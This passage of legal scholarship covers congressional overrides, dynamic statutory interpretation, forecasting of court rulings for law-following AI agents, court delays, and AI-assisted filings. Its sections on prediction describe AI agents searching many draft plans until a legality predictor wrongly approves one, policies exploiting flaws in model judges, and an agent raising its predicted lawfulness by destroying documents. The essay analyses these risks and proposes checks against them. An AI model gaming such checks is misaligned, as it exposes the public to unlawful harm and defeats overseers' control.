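Congress overrides the Supreme Court's interpretations of statutes more often than scholars once believed. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) identified 276 rulings that Congress overrode in those 45 years, or about six a year. Agencies had taken part in 70% of the cases, and Congress adopted the agency's view over the Court's in three-quarters of those, or roughly half of all overrides. Such overrides may matter more now that courts owe agencies less deference.

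Congress has also become less likely to override courts' interpretations of statutes. The election law scholar Richard Hasen counted about 12 overrides in each two-year Congress between 1975 and 1990, and fewer than 3 between 2001 and 2012. Christiansen and Eskridge count differently and regard the 1990s as a golden age of overrides, but they agree that the number fell after 1999. All three scholars blame growing hostility between the political parties. According to SCOTUSblog, they differ mainly over whether the decline is permanent. Christiansen and Eskridge expect pressure from agencies, states and interest groups to bring overrides back.

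Even a popular bill to override a court ruling can take years to pass. In 1989 several Supreme Court rulings made it harder for workers to win discrimination suits. Congress passed a bill in 1990 to reverse several of them, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. A compromise became law in November 1991. Congress's failure to override a ruling is therefore weak evidence that it approves of the ruling. It may only mean that the gain wasn't worth the effort, as with the 16-metre ruling.

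### Telling correction from drift

*The Location and Limits of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* distinguishes a judge's sincere effort to carry out the legislature's instruction from an attempt to reach the best policy in the case at hand. It also recognises that a new reading can serve the original instruction better than the old one when conditions have changed. This suggests testing a new reading by identifying what changed between it and the old one.

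In the river example, suppose the enacting legislature chose 50 metres to keep pesticide out of the water, and farmers then switch to a spray that travels twice as far. A court that now reads "near" as 100 metres is correcting the number to keep the protection the same. The court that moved from 30 metres to 60 after two elections drifted, because it had learned nothing new about rivers or sprays. One way to tell correction from drift is to hold the facts constant and imagine a different Congress or different judges. If the reading would change with them, the statute's purpose isn't determining it.

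The purpose also has to come from evidence older than the dispute. Otherwise a judge can describe it so that the preferred result follows.

| Ruling | What had changed | The settled aim | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maxwell* (1921) | Women could vote | To draw jurors from the voters | Correction |
| *Weber* (1979) | Experience showed that colour-blind hiring left skilled jobs closed | Disputed: to open jobs, or to ignore race | Depends on the aim |
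| *Bob Jones* (1983) | Law and policy had turned against segregation | To exempt bodies that benefit the public | Mostly correction |
| *Bostock* (2020) | Mainly how lawyers and judges saw the claim | To stop sex from affecting jobs, with gay workers not considered | Unclear |

The test works best where the legislature had a settled aim and circumstances later changed. It gives no answer for *Weber*, where people who knew the history well disagreed about what Congress was trying to do. A new reading nearly always looks like a correction if the aim is stated more generally, and like drift if it is stated more specifically.

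### Agents that learn from old rulings

An AI agent that learns law from past decisions can give wrong answers even if it reads every decision correctly. In his *Bostock* dissent, Kavanaugh noted that the first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether Title VII protects gay employees had all said it does not, as had all thirty judges on those cases. An agent trained on those opinions would have told an employer in 2016 that the law was settled, which was good advice at the time. The same answer would be wrong after the Supreme Court decided *Bostock* in June 2020, but the thirty judges' votes in the training data would still support it.

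Overrides are harder to spot, because Congress changes the law without changing the text of the old opinion. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at the tyre company Goodyear, had complained about unequal pay too late, because the time limit ran from each decision about her pay. In January 2009 Congress changed the law so that every unequal pay cheque restarts the time limit. Courts are also slow to adjust. Brian Broughman and Deborah Widiss found that citations to a precedent fall much less after Congress overrides it than after the Supreme Court overrules it.

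In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that its earlier decisions upholding agencies' actions under *Chevron* remain binding, even though courts may no longer use *Chevron*'s method. An agent would face the subtler problem of following those results without using the reasoning behind them, when thousands of opinions contain both.

Giving the agent an up-to-date record of which rulings still stand would prevent many of these mistakes. The agent would also need to know when the conduct took place, since an amendment may not apply to earlier conduct. A frozen reward model trained on old rulings will also keep rewarding superseded answers until developers retrain it.

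An agent could instead try to update the law itself by working out what a statute's purpose now requires, a freedom Brudney and D'Amato would deny to judges. A judge who does this has to publish an opinion, which a higher court can reverse and Congress can override. An agent's reading may shape thousands of private decisions before any court or legislator learns of it.

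## Whether court decisions can be predicted well enough to guide an AI agent

An AI agent usually has to decide whether a plan is legal before any court has considered it, so one proposal is for it to predict how a court would rule. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records this idea from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025. It describes this task, known as judgment prediction, as crucial for law-following AI.

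The main attraction of predicting rulings is that an agent would need to consult a human lawyer only about doubtful legal questions. Consulting one about every question would be slow and expensive. The proposal doesn't specify which court the agent should predict, and the Tenth Circuit and the Tax Court might well rule differently on a scheme like Project Soy.

### When the agent should act

The simplest way to use a forecast is to set a threshold, *t*. The agent acts on a plan only if *q*, the predicted chance that a court would find the plan lawful, is greater than *t*.

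The threshold should depend on how much harm an illegal act does. Suppose a lawful plan produces 1 unit of benefit and an illegal one does 9 units of harm. If *q* is the probability that the plan is lawful, the expected value of acting is *q* − 9(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 90%.

An AI henchman would do a similar calculation, with two differences. The 9 is the harm to everyone, whereas a henchman would count only the penalty its client might face. And *q* has to be the chance of a favourable ruling from a court that knows all the facts, because otherwise the agent could raise *q* by destroying documents.

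A forecaster is calibrated if its percentages match how often things happen. For example, of the plans it gives a 95% chance of being lawful, 95% should turn out to be lawful. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts only how often the forecaster puts a plan on the right side of 50%.

| Forecaster | Predicted chance of being lawful | Number of plans | Number actually lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
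| Overconfident | 95% | 80 | 68 |
| Overconfident | 5% | 20 | 2 |
| Calibrated | 95% | 40 | 38 |
| Calibrated | 65% | 40 | 26 |
| Calibrated | 30% | 20 | 6 |

The overconfident forecaster gets 86 plans right and the calibrated one gets 78. But with a threshold of 90%, an agent using the overconfident forecaster carries out 80 plans, 12 of them illegal, for a total value of 68 − (9 × 12) = −40. An agent using the calibrated forecaster carries out 40 plans, 2 of them illegal, for a total value of 38 − (9 × 2) = 20.

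The second agent's caution also leads it to turn down 32 lawful plans. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a useful forecaster also has to separate the safe plans from the doubtful ones. A forecaster that rated every plan at 70% would be perfectly calibrated here, but the agent would never act.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which tests forecasts of whether cancer drug trials will be completed, points out that a model can rank trials well but be so badly calibrated that giving every trial the same probability would be more accurate.

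### Early forecasts and what they had to beat

Most early forecasting research concerned the US Supreme Court, where guessing that the party that appealed will win is usually right. That party has historically won 66% of the time or more, according to the Supreme Court analyst Adam Feldman. The justices choose their cases, and they tend to choose ones they think the lower court got wrong.

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes the main attempts to predict decisions more accurately. In 2004, Theodore Ruger and colleagues reported a contest to predict the outcomes of cases in the Supreme Court's 2002 term. Their algorithm used six facts about each case, such as which court it came from and what kinds of parties were involved. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while legal experts working from their own knowledge got 59%. Combining the experts' votes on each case raised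 their score to 66%.

In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model that predicted 70% of outcomes across nearly two centuries of the Court's decisions. Stiglitz reran Ruger's method and the 2017 model on the term that began in October 2024. Ruger's method got 72% of cases right and the 2017 model got 75%, but predicting a reversal of the lower court every time would have got 73%.

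In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy in predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They chose equal numbers of cases with and without violations, so guessing would have scored 50%. But their system read parts of the court's own judgments, including its statement of the facts.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites an objection to such tests by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, who point out that many systems rely on information that exists only after the court has decided. A judge who writes up the facts already knows who won, and may leave out facts that didn't affect the result. A system that reads the Tenth Circuit's account of the facts in *Liberty Global* therefore has a large hint about the outcome that nobody advising the company in 2018 had.

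### Forecasts of cases that came later

Language models can also appear to predict a ruling that they actually remember. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives the example of a woman who appealed after the government denied her disability benefits. The researchers asked a model to forecast the outcome of the appeal from what people knew in December 2017, two months before the court ruled against her. With one prompting method, the model gave her no chance of winning, and all five claims it gave in support described the court's decision.

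Testing models on recent decisions makes it less likely that they remember the outcomes from training, although the results can be hard to interpret. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found that nine models were between 0.3 and 3 points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on decisions up to 2023. But two models whose training data ended before 2025 lost no more accuracy than some newer models, so memory may not explain the drop.

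Stiglitz avoided much of the problem by training a language model on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and testing it on the 2024 term. The model predicted 82% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 76% for a website that pools human forecasts. But the test included only 56 cases. The model got 46 right, five more than it would have by always predicting reversal. It identified 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court.

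The model's probabilities were also fairly good. Stiglitz measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). The model scored 0.16 on cases. By my calculation, forecasting that term's actual reversal rate, 73%, for every case would have scored about 0.20.

However, the model used the lower court's decision, both sides' briefs and the justices' questions at oral argument. When Stiglitz trained a version without the oral argument, its accuracy fell to 71%, slightly worse than always predicting reversal. An agent deciding whether to carry out a plan has none of these materials, because no dispute exists yet.

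In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the following term. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' skill, since much of the accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological divisions. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the justices then decided on narrow technical grounds. A tax scheme that depends on the word "relevant" is more like those cases than the ones the models predicted well.

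Lera and colleagues' study is more relevant to an agent's everyday decisions, because it covers 102,721 ordinary civil cases in state and federal courts. Their system predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the documents filed by the time of the prediction. They trained it on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

| Forecast | Correct | Always choosing the most common outcome |
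|---|---|---|
| Ruger's method, 2024 Supreme Court term | 72% | 73% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's method, same term | 75% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model, same term | 82% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument, same term | 71% | 73% |
| Lera and colleagues' system, civil cases | 61% | 45% |

When Lera and colleagues' system gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, which is reliable enough for the threshold rule. But it made forecasts that strong for only about one filing in twenty, so an agent with a 90% threshold could rarely act on them in a litigated dispute. Everyday conduct should be easier to judge, since most of it never leads to a lawsuit.

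### Language models in the judge's place

An agent could decide the case itself instead of predicting how a court would rule. Experiments with language models as judges suggest that the two answers would differ.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy didn't, which was also true of law students in the same experiment. The judges, by contrast, were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

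Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a problem about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises the result from a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and correctly. Posner thinks the models follow the rules this way because they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which omits much of what influences judges.

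An agent needs to know how actual judges will rule, even if consistently applying the rules might be a virtue in a judge. If sympathy sways judges, a model that ignores sympathy will predict their rulings badly unless it treats predicting a ruling as a different task from making one.

Kolt contrasts these two studies with Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Choi found that models' answers about what legal texts mean can change with the wording of the question and the choice of model. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

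*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on hard questions from real cases in which the judges had disagreed. The models sided with the winning party between 46% and 54% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve.

These findings may be compatible, because Posner and Saran's second problem had rules that settled the answer, while the other tests used questions with less clear answers. A model that applies settled rules perfectly can still be unreliable where the rules don't settle the answer, which is where people who design loopholes tend to work.

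### Plans unlike any past case

Lera and colleagues' system predicts outcomes much as a lawyer does, by finding the most similar earlier cases and looking at how they ended. Its five most informative measurements were all plaintiffs' success rates in similar cases. A new kind of scheme has no close match, so earlier outcomes are little help in predicting how a court would rule on it.

More information doesn't seem to help with the most uncertain cases. When Lera and colleagues gave the system the full text of filings and the records of the judges and law firms, its forecasts improved for the clearer cases but not for these. Forecasts also didn't become more certain as a case went on, once the researchers controlled for the case's length. Disputes about business law and intellectual property, and those involving companies, were among the hardest to predict.

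A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about novel plans. Suppose it gives each of 100 plans a 95% chance of being lawful. Ninety are routine and all lawful, while ten are novel and only five of those are lawful. In total 95 of the 100 are lawful, so the forecaster passes a calibration test, yet an agent that picks the novel plans will break the law half the time. The developer would have to test novel plans separately, and there may be too few past examples to do that.

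As a partial remedy, the agent can check how closely any past case resembles the current one. If none is close, it can stop and ask a lawyer, whatever percentage the forecaster gives. This check would have flagged a scheme with sixteen drafts and a springing debt, though perhaps not one that resembled lawful transactions on the surface.

Past cases are also a selected sample, since parties settle many disputes and never take many others to court. Lera and colleagues included settlements, which ended 34% of their cases, but a settlement doesn't show whether the defendant's conduct was lawful. A plaintiff's loss doesn't always show this either, because courts dismiss some suits on procedural grounds. If people who sue over a certain kind of pollution often miss the filing deadline, a system trained on these outcomes could learn that the pollution carries little risk of liability, and an agent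 might then treat it as legal.

The developer could train only on rulings about whether the conduct was lawful, which is what the threshold rule calls for. But that would leave fewer cases, and they would be the unusual ones that neither settled nor ended on procedural grounds.

### Searching for plans that the predictor approves

So far, the agent has had one plan and one forecast. But a capable agent can draft hundreds of plans and keep the most profitable one that meets the threshold, which changes how useful the forecast is.

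Suppose the agent drafts 10 lawful plans worth 50 each and 100 illegal plans worth 100 each. The predictor approves every lawful plan and wrongly approves only 2% of the illegal ones. On average it approves 12 plans, of which 10 are lawful, so someone who picked an approved plan at random would usually obey the law. But the agent picks the most valuable, and any illegal plan that gets through is worth more than all the lawful ones. If the predictor's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one illegal plan gets through is

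1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The agent therefore breaks the law 87% of the time, even though its predictor catches 98% of illegal plans. With 10 illegal drafts instead of 100, it would break the law 18% of the time. This can happen whenever the agent searches widely and prefers profitable plans, even if it doesn't intend to break the law or know which plans are illegal. Policies in training found the flaws in model judges in much the same way, without anyone asking them to.

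In reality the mistakes would not be independent. If all 100 drafts are versions of one scheme, the predictor may reject every one for the same reason, which makes the danger smaller. But if the predictor consistently makes the same error, such as approving any plan that includes a basic business transaction, the agent may find that error after a few drafts and then exploit it every time. O'Keefe and colleagues include the risk of gaming by people or systems among the things to check before relying on a test.

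The developer could use a second predictor, which the agent never consults, to check the agent's final plan. If the second predictor also misses 2% of illegal plans, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the chance of an illegal plan getting past both falls to about 1.7%. But language models often make the same mistakes. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, the three models' answers matched one another more often than they matched the courts' decisions. If the second predictor repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the chance would be 43%.

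I think a record of the rejected drafts would help more. A plan that a predictor approved on the first attempt is a safer choice than one it approved after rejecting 98 similar plans, even if both scored 95%. The developer could have the agent report the whole search to a person, or stop after a few rejections and ask for advice.

### A forecast without a reason

Hart objected that judges can't decide a case by predicting their own decision. An AI agent can avoid this problem because it predicts someone else's decision, but the probability it predicts is a poor substitute for a legal reason.

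Suppose an agent refuses to carry out a client's plan because it estimates a 62% chance that a court would find the plan lawful. The client wants to know what to change, but can't tell from that number whether the problem is a missing licence, a false statement or the whole idea. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that prediction is "not the whole picture" and that explanation is crucial in many settings. One method they describe is the argument graph, which shows each legal argument and how it supports the conclusion. Researchers have built these graphs for areas such as US trade secret law and the ownership of wild animals, and are now trying to combine them with language models.

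A forecast can also be correct for reasons that shouldn't count. The results of similar cases were the most informative facts in Lera and colleagues' system, but the types of parties, the court system and the amount of money the plaintiff wanted were among the next most informative. If poor tenants tend to lose because they have no lawyers, a good forecaster will rate a plan that harms poor tenants as safer than the same plan aimed at a company. A law-following agent shouldn't treat that rating as evidence that the plan is lawful.

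Asking a language model to explain its forecast may not expose the problem, because the explanation may not describe what produced the forecast. Posner made the same point about AI judges in his lecture. The legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi goes further and argues against AI judges even if their opinions are as persuasive as a human judge's. He holds that a legal decision has to come from the reasons that justify it, and that a machine that produces the right answer and a plausible justification has not decided for those reasons.

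Afrouzi's argument applies less directly to an agent choosing its own conduct, because the agent doesn't exercise a judge's authority over other people. I worry more about courts relying on the same forecasts. Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that it might take "a great deal of courage" for a judge to go against a confident prediction of who should win. If judges often lacked that courage, the forecasts would become more accurate partly because they influenced the rulings.

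### The legal singularity

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a "legal singularity", a future in which better prediction by computers removes nearly all uncertainty about what the law requires, so that people can learn their rights and duties as they act. A driver could find out what speed is reasonable on a wet night while driving, instead of waiting for a court to decide.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, presents a thought experiment set in 2030. Human legislators in a new democratic country write its laws, and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model rules on past conduct and gives advisory opinions to people who want to know beforehand whether something is legal. Kieffaber argues that consistent textualists have to welcome this arrangement.

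Judge.AI would solve the forecasting problem, because the predictor and the judge would be the same model. But it would remove most of what distinguishes a court from a fixed reward. An agent could submit a hundred versions of a tax scheme for advisory opinions and carry out the one that passed. If the model stayed the same and the agent described the facts honestly, the later ruling would repeat any mistake in the advisory opinion. The country could let Judge.AI depart from its advisory opinions based on how people had used them, but people would then be uncertain about the law again.

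Near-perfect prediction could also stop the law from developing. Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ended legal segregation in state schools in 1954. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, had doubted that he had the votes, and Stiglitz thinks a model trained on earlier decisions would probably have forecast a defeat. People who trusted that forecast might never have sued. Courts mostly adapt the law through small distinctions in less famous cases, and they can't make those distinctions if the parties settle. The predictors might also get worse, because they would have fewer new rulings to train on.

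He therefore thinks the best amount of predictability is between none and total, and suggests ways for courts to adjust it. Some federal appeals courts already don't name a panel's judges until the morning of the hearing, while the one in Washington, DC usually names them about two months before. Courts could also publish more opinions without naming the author, which would make it harder to learn each judge's leanings. These measures would make courts harder to game, but would also make it harder for an honest agent to tell whether its plan is lawful.

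## Whether courts decide fast enough to matter

Adjudication lag is the time between conduct and a final ruling on it. People who can't predict the ruling have to wait for it, and meanwhile whoever holds the disputed money can use it. When the lag is long, someone who exploits a loophole can therefore come out ahead even after losing in court.

### How long a ruling takes

Half of the civil cases that ended in US federal trial courts in the year to June 2026 had lasted 6.9 months or less, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). In the year to September 2025, only 1,462 of 355,243 civil cases ended by trial, or about one in 243, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. Cases that reach trial take much longer.

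| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| Federal trial courts, from filing to the end of a civil case | 6.9 months |
| Federal trial courts, from filing to a civil trial | 33.7 months |
| The federal trial court in Washington, DC, from filing to a civil trial | 66.4 months |
| All federal appeals courts, from notice of appeal to decision | 9.9 months |
| The fastest appeals court (Eighth Circuit) | 5.8 months |
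| The Tenth Circuit, which decided *Liberty Global* | 10.4 months |
| The slowest appeals court (Second Circuit) | 15.9 months |

The overall figure for appeals comes from U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) and covers the year to March. The figures for individual circuits come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026) and cover the year to June.

The 6.9-month median does not show that courts have no backlog, because it includes a case only once the case ends. A year earlier, the median was 22.5 months because judges that year closed about 190,000 more cases than the year before, many of them very old. In June 2026, 26% of pending civil cases (125,478) were more than three years old.

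The official measure of speed in tax disputes is rougher. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Congressional Budget Justification, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a judge who tries a case generally issues a written opinion within a year of the trial. The court closed 20,961 cases in fiscal 2025 and issued 187 opinions, so nearly all of its cases ended without one.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026) reports that the state's tax court received 1,251 appeals in fiscal 2025, and that the number pending rose by 221 to 1,126. The court must therefore have disposed of about 1,030 appeals, so its backlog is about 13 months of work at that rate.

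All these figures measure time from when somebody goes to court, whereas adjudication lag starts with the conduct. More than seven years passed between Project Soy and the Tenth Circuit's ruling on it. Small disputes can take even longer. Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief* (2026) describes a couple who left $93,200 of retirement income off their 2016 return. They settled the tax, but in August 2026 the Tax Court was still dealing with their request to cancel $1,649 of interest.

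### What delay is worth

Suppose someone gains 100 today, and eight years later a court orders them to repay it without interest. If their money earns 8% a year, they can cover the repayment by setting aside 100 / 1.08^8 ≈ 54 now, and keep the other 46 even though they lost the case.

If they also owe interest at 8%, the bill after eight years is 185, and they would have to set aside the full 100 to pay it, so the advantage disappears. It returns if the schemer's money earns more than 8%, as it might in a fast-growing company.

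| What a schemer who is certain to lose keeps, out of 100 | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest, money earns 8% | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| 5% interest, money earns 8% | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| 8% interest, money earns 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% interest, money earns 15% | 12 | 27 | 39 |

Delay also changes the earlier formula for what a scheme is worth. If *G* is the gain, *F* the penalty, *p* the chance of defeat, *i* the interest a court charges, *r* what the schemer's money earns and *T* the years until the ruling, the value is

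*G* − *p* × (*G* + *F*) × ((1 + *i*) / (1 + *r*))^*T*.

With a gain of 100, a penalty of 40 and an 80% chance of defeat, a scheme is worth −12 if the court rules at once, but 39 if the ruling takes eight years and no interest is charged. With that delay, even a scheme certain to fail is worth 24, so a 40% penalty no longer deters anyone.

US tax law mostly avoids this result by charging interest on both unpaid tax and penalties. The rate is the government's short-term borrowing rate plus three percentage points, or five points for large corporate debts. The interest matters most in the Tax Court, where taxpayers can typically wait until the case is over to pay the disputed tax (Taxgirl, 2026). Liberty Global, by contrast, was suing for a refund, so the government held the disputed money during the lawsuit.

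### Deadlines and gains that no court can reverse

Charging interest on what is owed doesn't help if the claim comes too late. The US tax authority normally has three years after a taxpayer files a return to demand more tax. It has six years if the taxpayer omitted more than a quarter of their gross income, and no time limit in cases of fraud. Limitation periods exist because evidence disappears and people need to know at some point that their affairs are settled, but they also benefit people whose schemes are hard to find.

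In *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply* (2012), the tax authority accused taxpayers of exaggerating what their property had cost them, which made their profit on selling it look small. It had missed the three-year deadline, so it argued that they had "omitted" income, which would have given it more time. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that exaggerating a cost is not omitting income. The taxpayers won, and the justices did not have to decide whether the scheme was lawful. Congress changed the deadline for such cases in 2015.

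Deadlines lower *p*, the chance of defeat in the formula. Suppose the tax authority would defeat 30% of schemes if there were no deadline. If it discovers a quarter of those schemes after the deadline, *p* falls to 22.5%.

Courts cannot undo some gains, even when a case is on time. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by keeping computer makers and users away from Netscape's rival web browser. The court noted that more than six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By then AOL had bought Netscape, whose browser had lost most of its users. Microsoft paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to settle the claims, but the payment could not give customers the competition they would have had in the late 1990s.

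A ruling this late, like a patch to a reward function, may stop the next company from doing the same thing, but the first company keeps most of its gain.

### Schemes that arrive faster than rulings

Some people who write about AI regulation argue that AI could make this problem much worse. Broad legal standards work well when strange schemes are rare, because judges have time to consider each one on its merits. If AI lets many people produce plausible schemes with little effort, each scheme can continue while a court works through the arguments. Passing new statutes may not help. Even if a legislature drafts a bill with the best model available, people could use newer models to find gaps in it by the time it takes effect.

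The argument gives each side five advantages.

| Governments and courts | People looking for loopholes |
|---|---|
| They set the terms on which anyone can win a lawsuit, and can create special bodies to hear disputes | They can adopt new AI tools sooner, with fewer procedures to follow |
| They can require licences and monitoring, which leaves less room for clever designs | They can change their plans faster than courts and legislatures respond |
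| They can outspend most private actors and reserve the strongest models for themselves | They may need to succeed only once, if the profits pay for the next legal fight |
| They can prepare rules in private and choose when to release them | They can read the rules, while regulators can't see their plans |
| They could use AI to make broad standards predictable, or to write far more detailed rules | They can attack areas of law that worked only because lawyers were expensive |

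Its fairly hopeful conclusion is that governments could protect a few high-stakes laws, though not the whole legal system, if they prepared in time.

Courts could fall further behind each year if AI increases the number of schemes they have to judge. Suppose a court can decide 100 schemes a year and receives 90, so nobody waits long. If AI raises the number received to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a year. After four years, 200 schemes are waiting and a new one takes two years to reach a judge. After eight years, the wait is four years. Where interest is low, the longer wait makes schemes more profitable, which encourages more people to try them.

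I think the length of the queue overstates the danger, because many schemes may raise the same legal question. One appeals ruling can settle hundreds of similar cases. If the 150 schemes are versions of ten designs, ten rulings might settle most of them. Rewording got old schemes past the patches in SocioHack, but it shouldn't work on a judge who considers the statute's purpose. Courts would have much more trouble keeping up if AI kept producing legal questions that no earlier ruling answered, or if judges felt bound by the statute's wording.

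### AI-assisted filings so far

AI seems to be adding to courts' work, though mostly through ordinary lawsuits. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. For two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of these cases, but the share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of cases involving someone without a lawyer rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

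The timing and the kinds of cases both fit the spread of chatbots. The increase is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a clear complaint is much of the work. It is nearly absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

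These cases take about as long as they used to, but they generate more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on). By mid-2025, a case without a lawyer averaged 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court had risen by 158%.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in self-represented plaintiffs and looked at how their cases ended. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the cases whose complaints showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win.

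Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults have also grown, and that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the last deep recession. Tools for detecting AI-written text are also unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, but one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

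Federal judges are also busy for other reasons. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) shows that petitions from immigration detainees had risen by about 8,500% in a year, and I doubt chatbots caused much of that increase.

Some litigants use AI to file more documents than courts can readily handle. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing documents on his own behalf in his case, after he allegedly flooded the trial court with them. A month earlier, a judge in British Columbia warned that courts cannot give such filings unlimited attention, according to Mach (2026) in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*. A ban protects other litigants who are waiting for the court, but a banned person who can't afford a lawyer may lose the chance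 to make a valid argument along with the bad ones.

There is little evidence that people are using AI to design avoidance schemes, and it comes mostly from simulations such as SocioHack, not from audits or court cases. A wave of new schemes would probably show up in the Tax Court, which has had fewer cases every year since 2021, down from 35,297 to 18,549. That decline isn't very reassuring, because the caseload depends heavily on how many taxpayers the government audits. Evidence from court cases would also come late, since a scheme that a company used in 2025 would appear on a return filed in 2026 and might not reach a judge until the end of the decade.

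### Ways to get an earlier answer

A preliminary injunction can stop conduct within weeks or months, before it does permanent damage. The judge has to act on a guess about who will win. In a 1986 case, Judge Richard Posner reduced the decision to a formula, under which a court should grant the injunction if

*P* × *H*p > (1 − *P*) × *H*d,

where *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win, *H*p the lasting harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses, and *H*d the lasting harm to the defendant if it wrongly agrees. If a small rival would lose 100 and the defendant only 30, the court should act whenever *P* is above 23%. It would then sometimes stop a company that is more than 70% likely to be obeying the law. Plaintiffs normally have to post security to cover that mistake. The opposite mistake happened in *Aereo*, where the trial court refused an injunction. Injunctions are also little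 use against tax schemes, since courts rarely treat a loss of money as irreparable.

Advance rulings answer a legal question before the conduct takes place. A US taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the tax authority, and an approval normally binds the authority if the description was accurate. However, nobody argues the other side, and the authority sees only the facts that the taxpayer supplies. It also refuses to rule on whether the economic substance doctrine applies, so advance rulings are unavailable for schemes like Project Soy. The refusal leaves honest companies uncertain, but it stops advisers from submitting one draft after another until one is approved.

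Disclosure duties help the tax authority find schemes sooner, though they don't settle whether a scheme is legal. US taxpayers must report transactions that resemble ones the authority has listed as abusive. If they don't, the authority's time to claim the tax doesn't run out until at least a year after someone discloses the transaction. These duties also bring paperwork and suspicion to people whose transactions only look like the listed ones. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022), the Sixth Circuit set one listing aside because the authority had not let the public comment first.

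The Treasury deliberately issues temporary regulations without first taking public comments, so they bind people immediately, before anyone affected can point out a mistake. A court may later throw them out, as Judge Jackson did in Liberty Global's case, where the Treasury ultimately gained nothing from the time it had saved.

Specialist tribunals save time because their judges already know the field. The Tax Court saves more time in disputes of up to $50,000 a year by letting taxpayers choose an informal trial with relaxed rules of evidence. Neither side can appeal, so mistakes go uncorrected. Giving up appeals for speed seems reasonable when the bill is small, but not when the case involves a new kind of tax scheme, because an appeal may set a precedent that settles many later cases.

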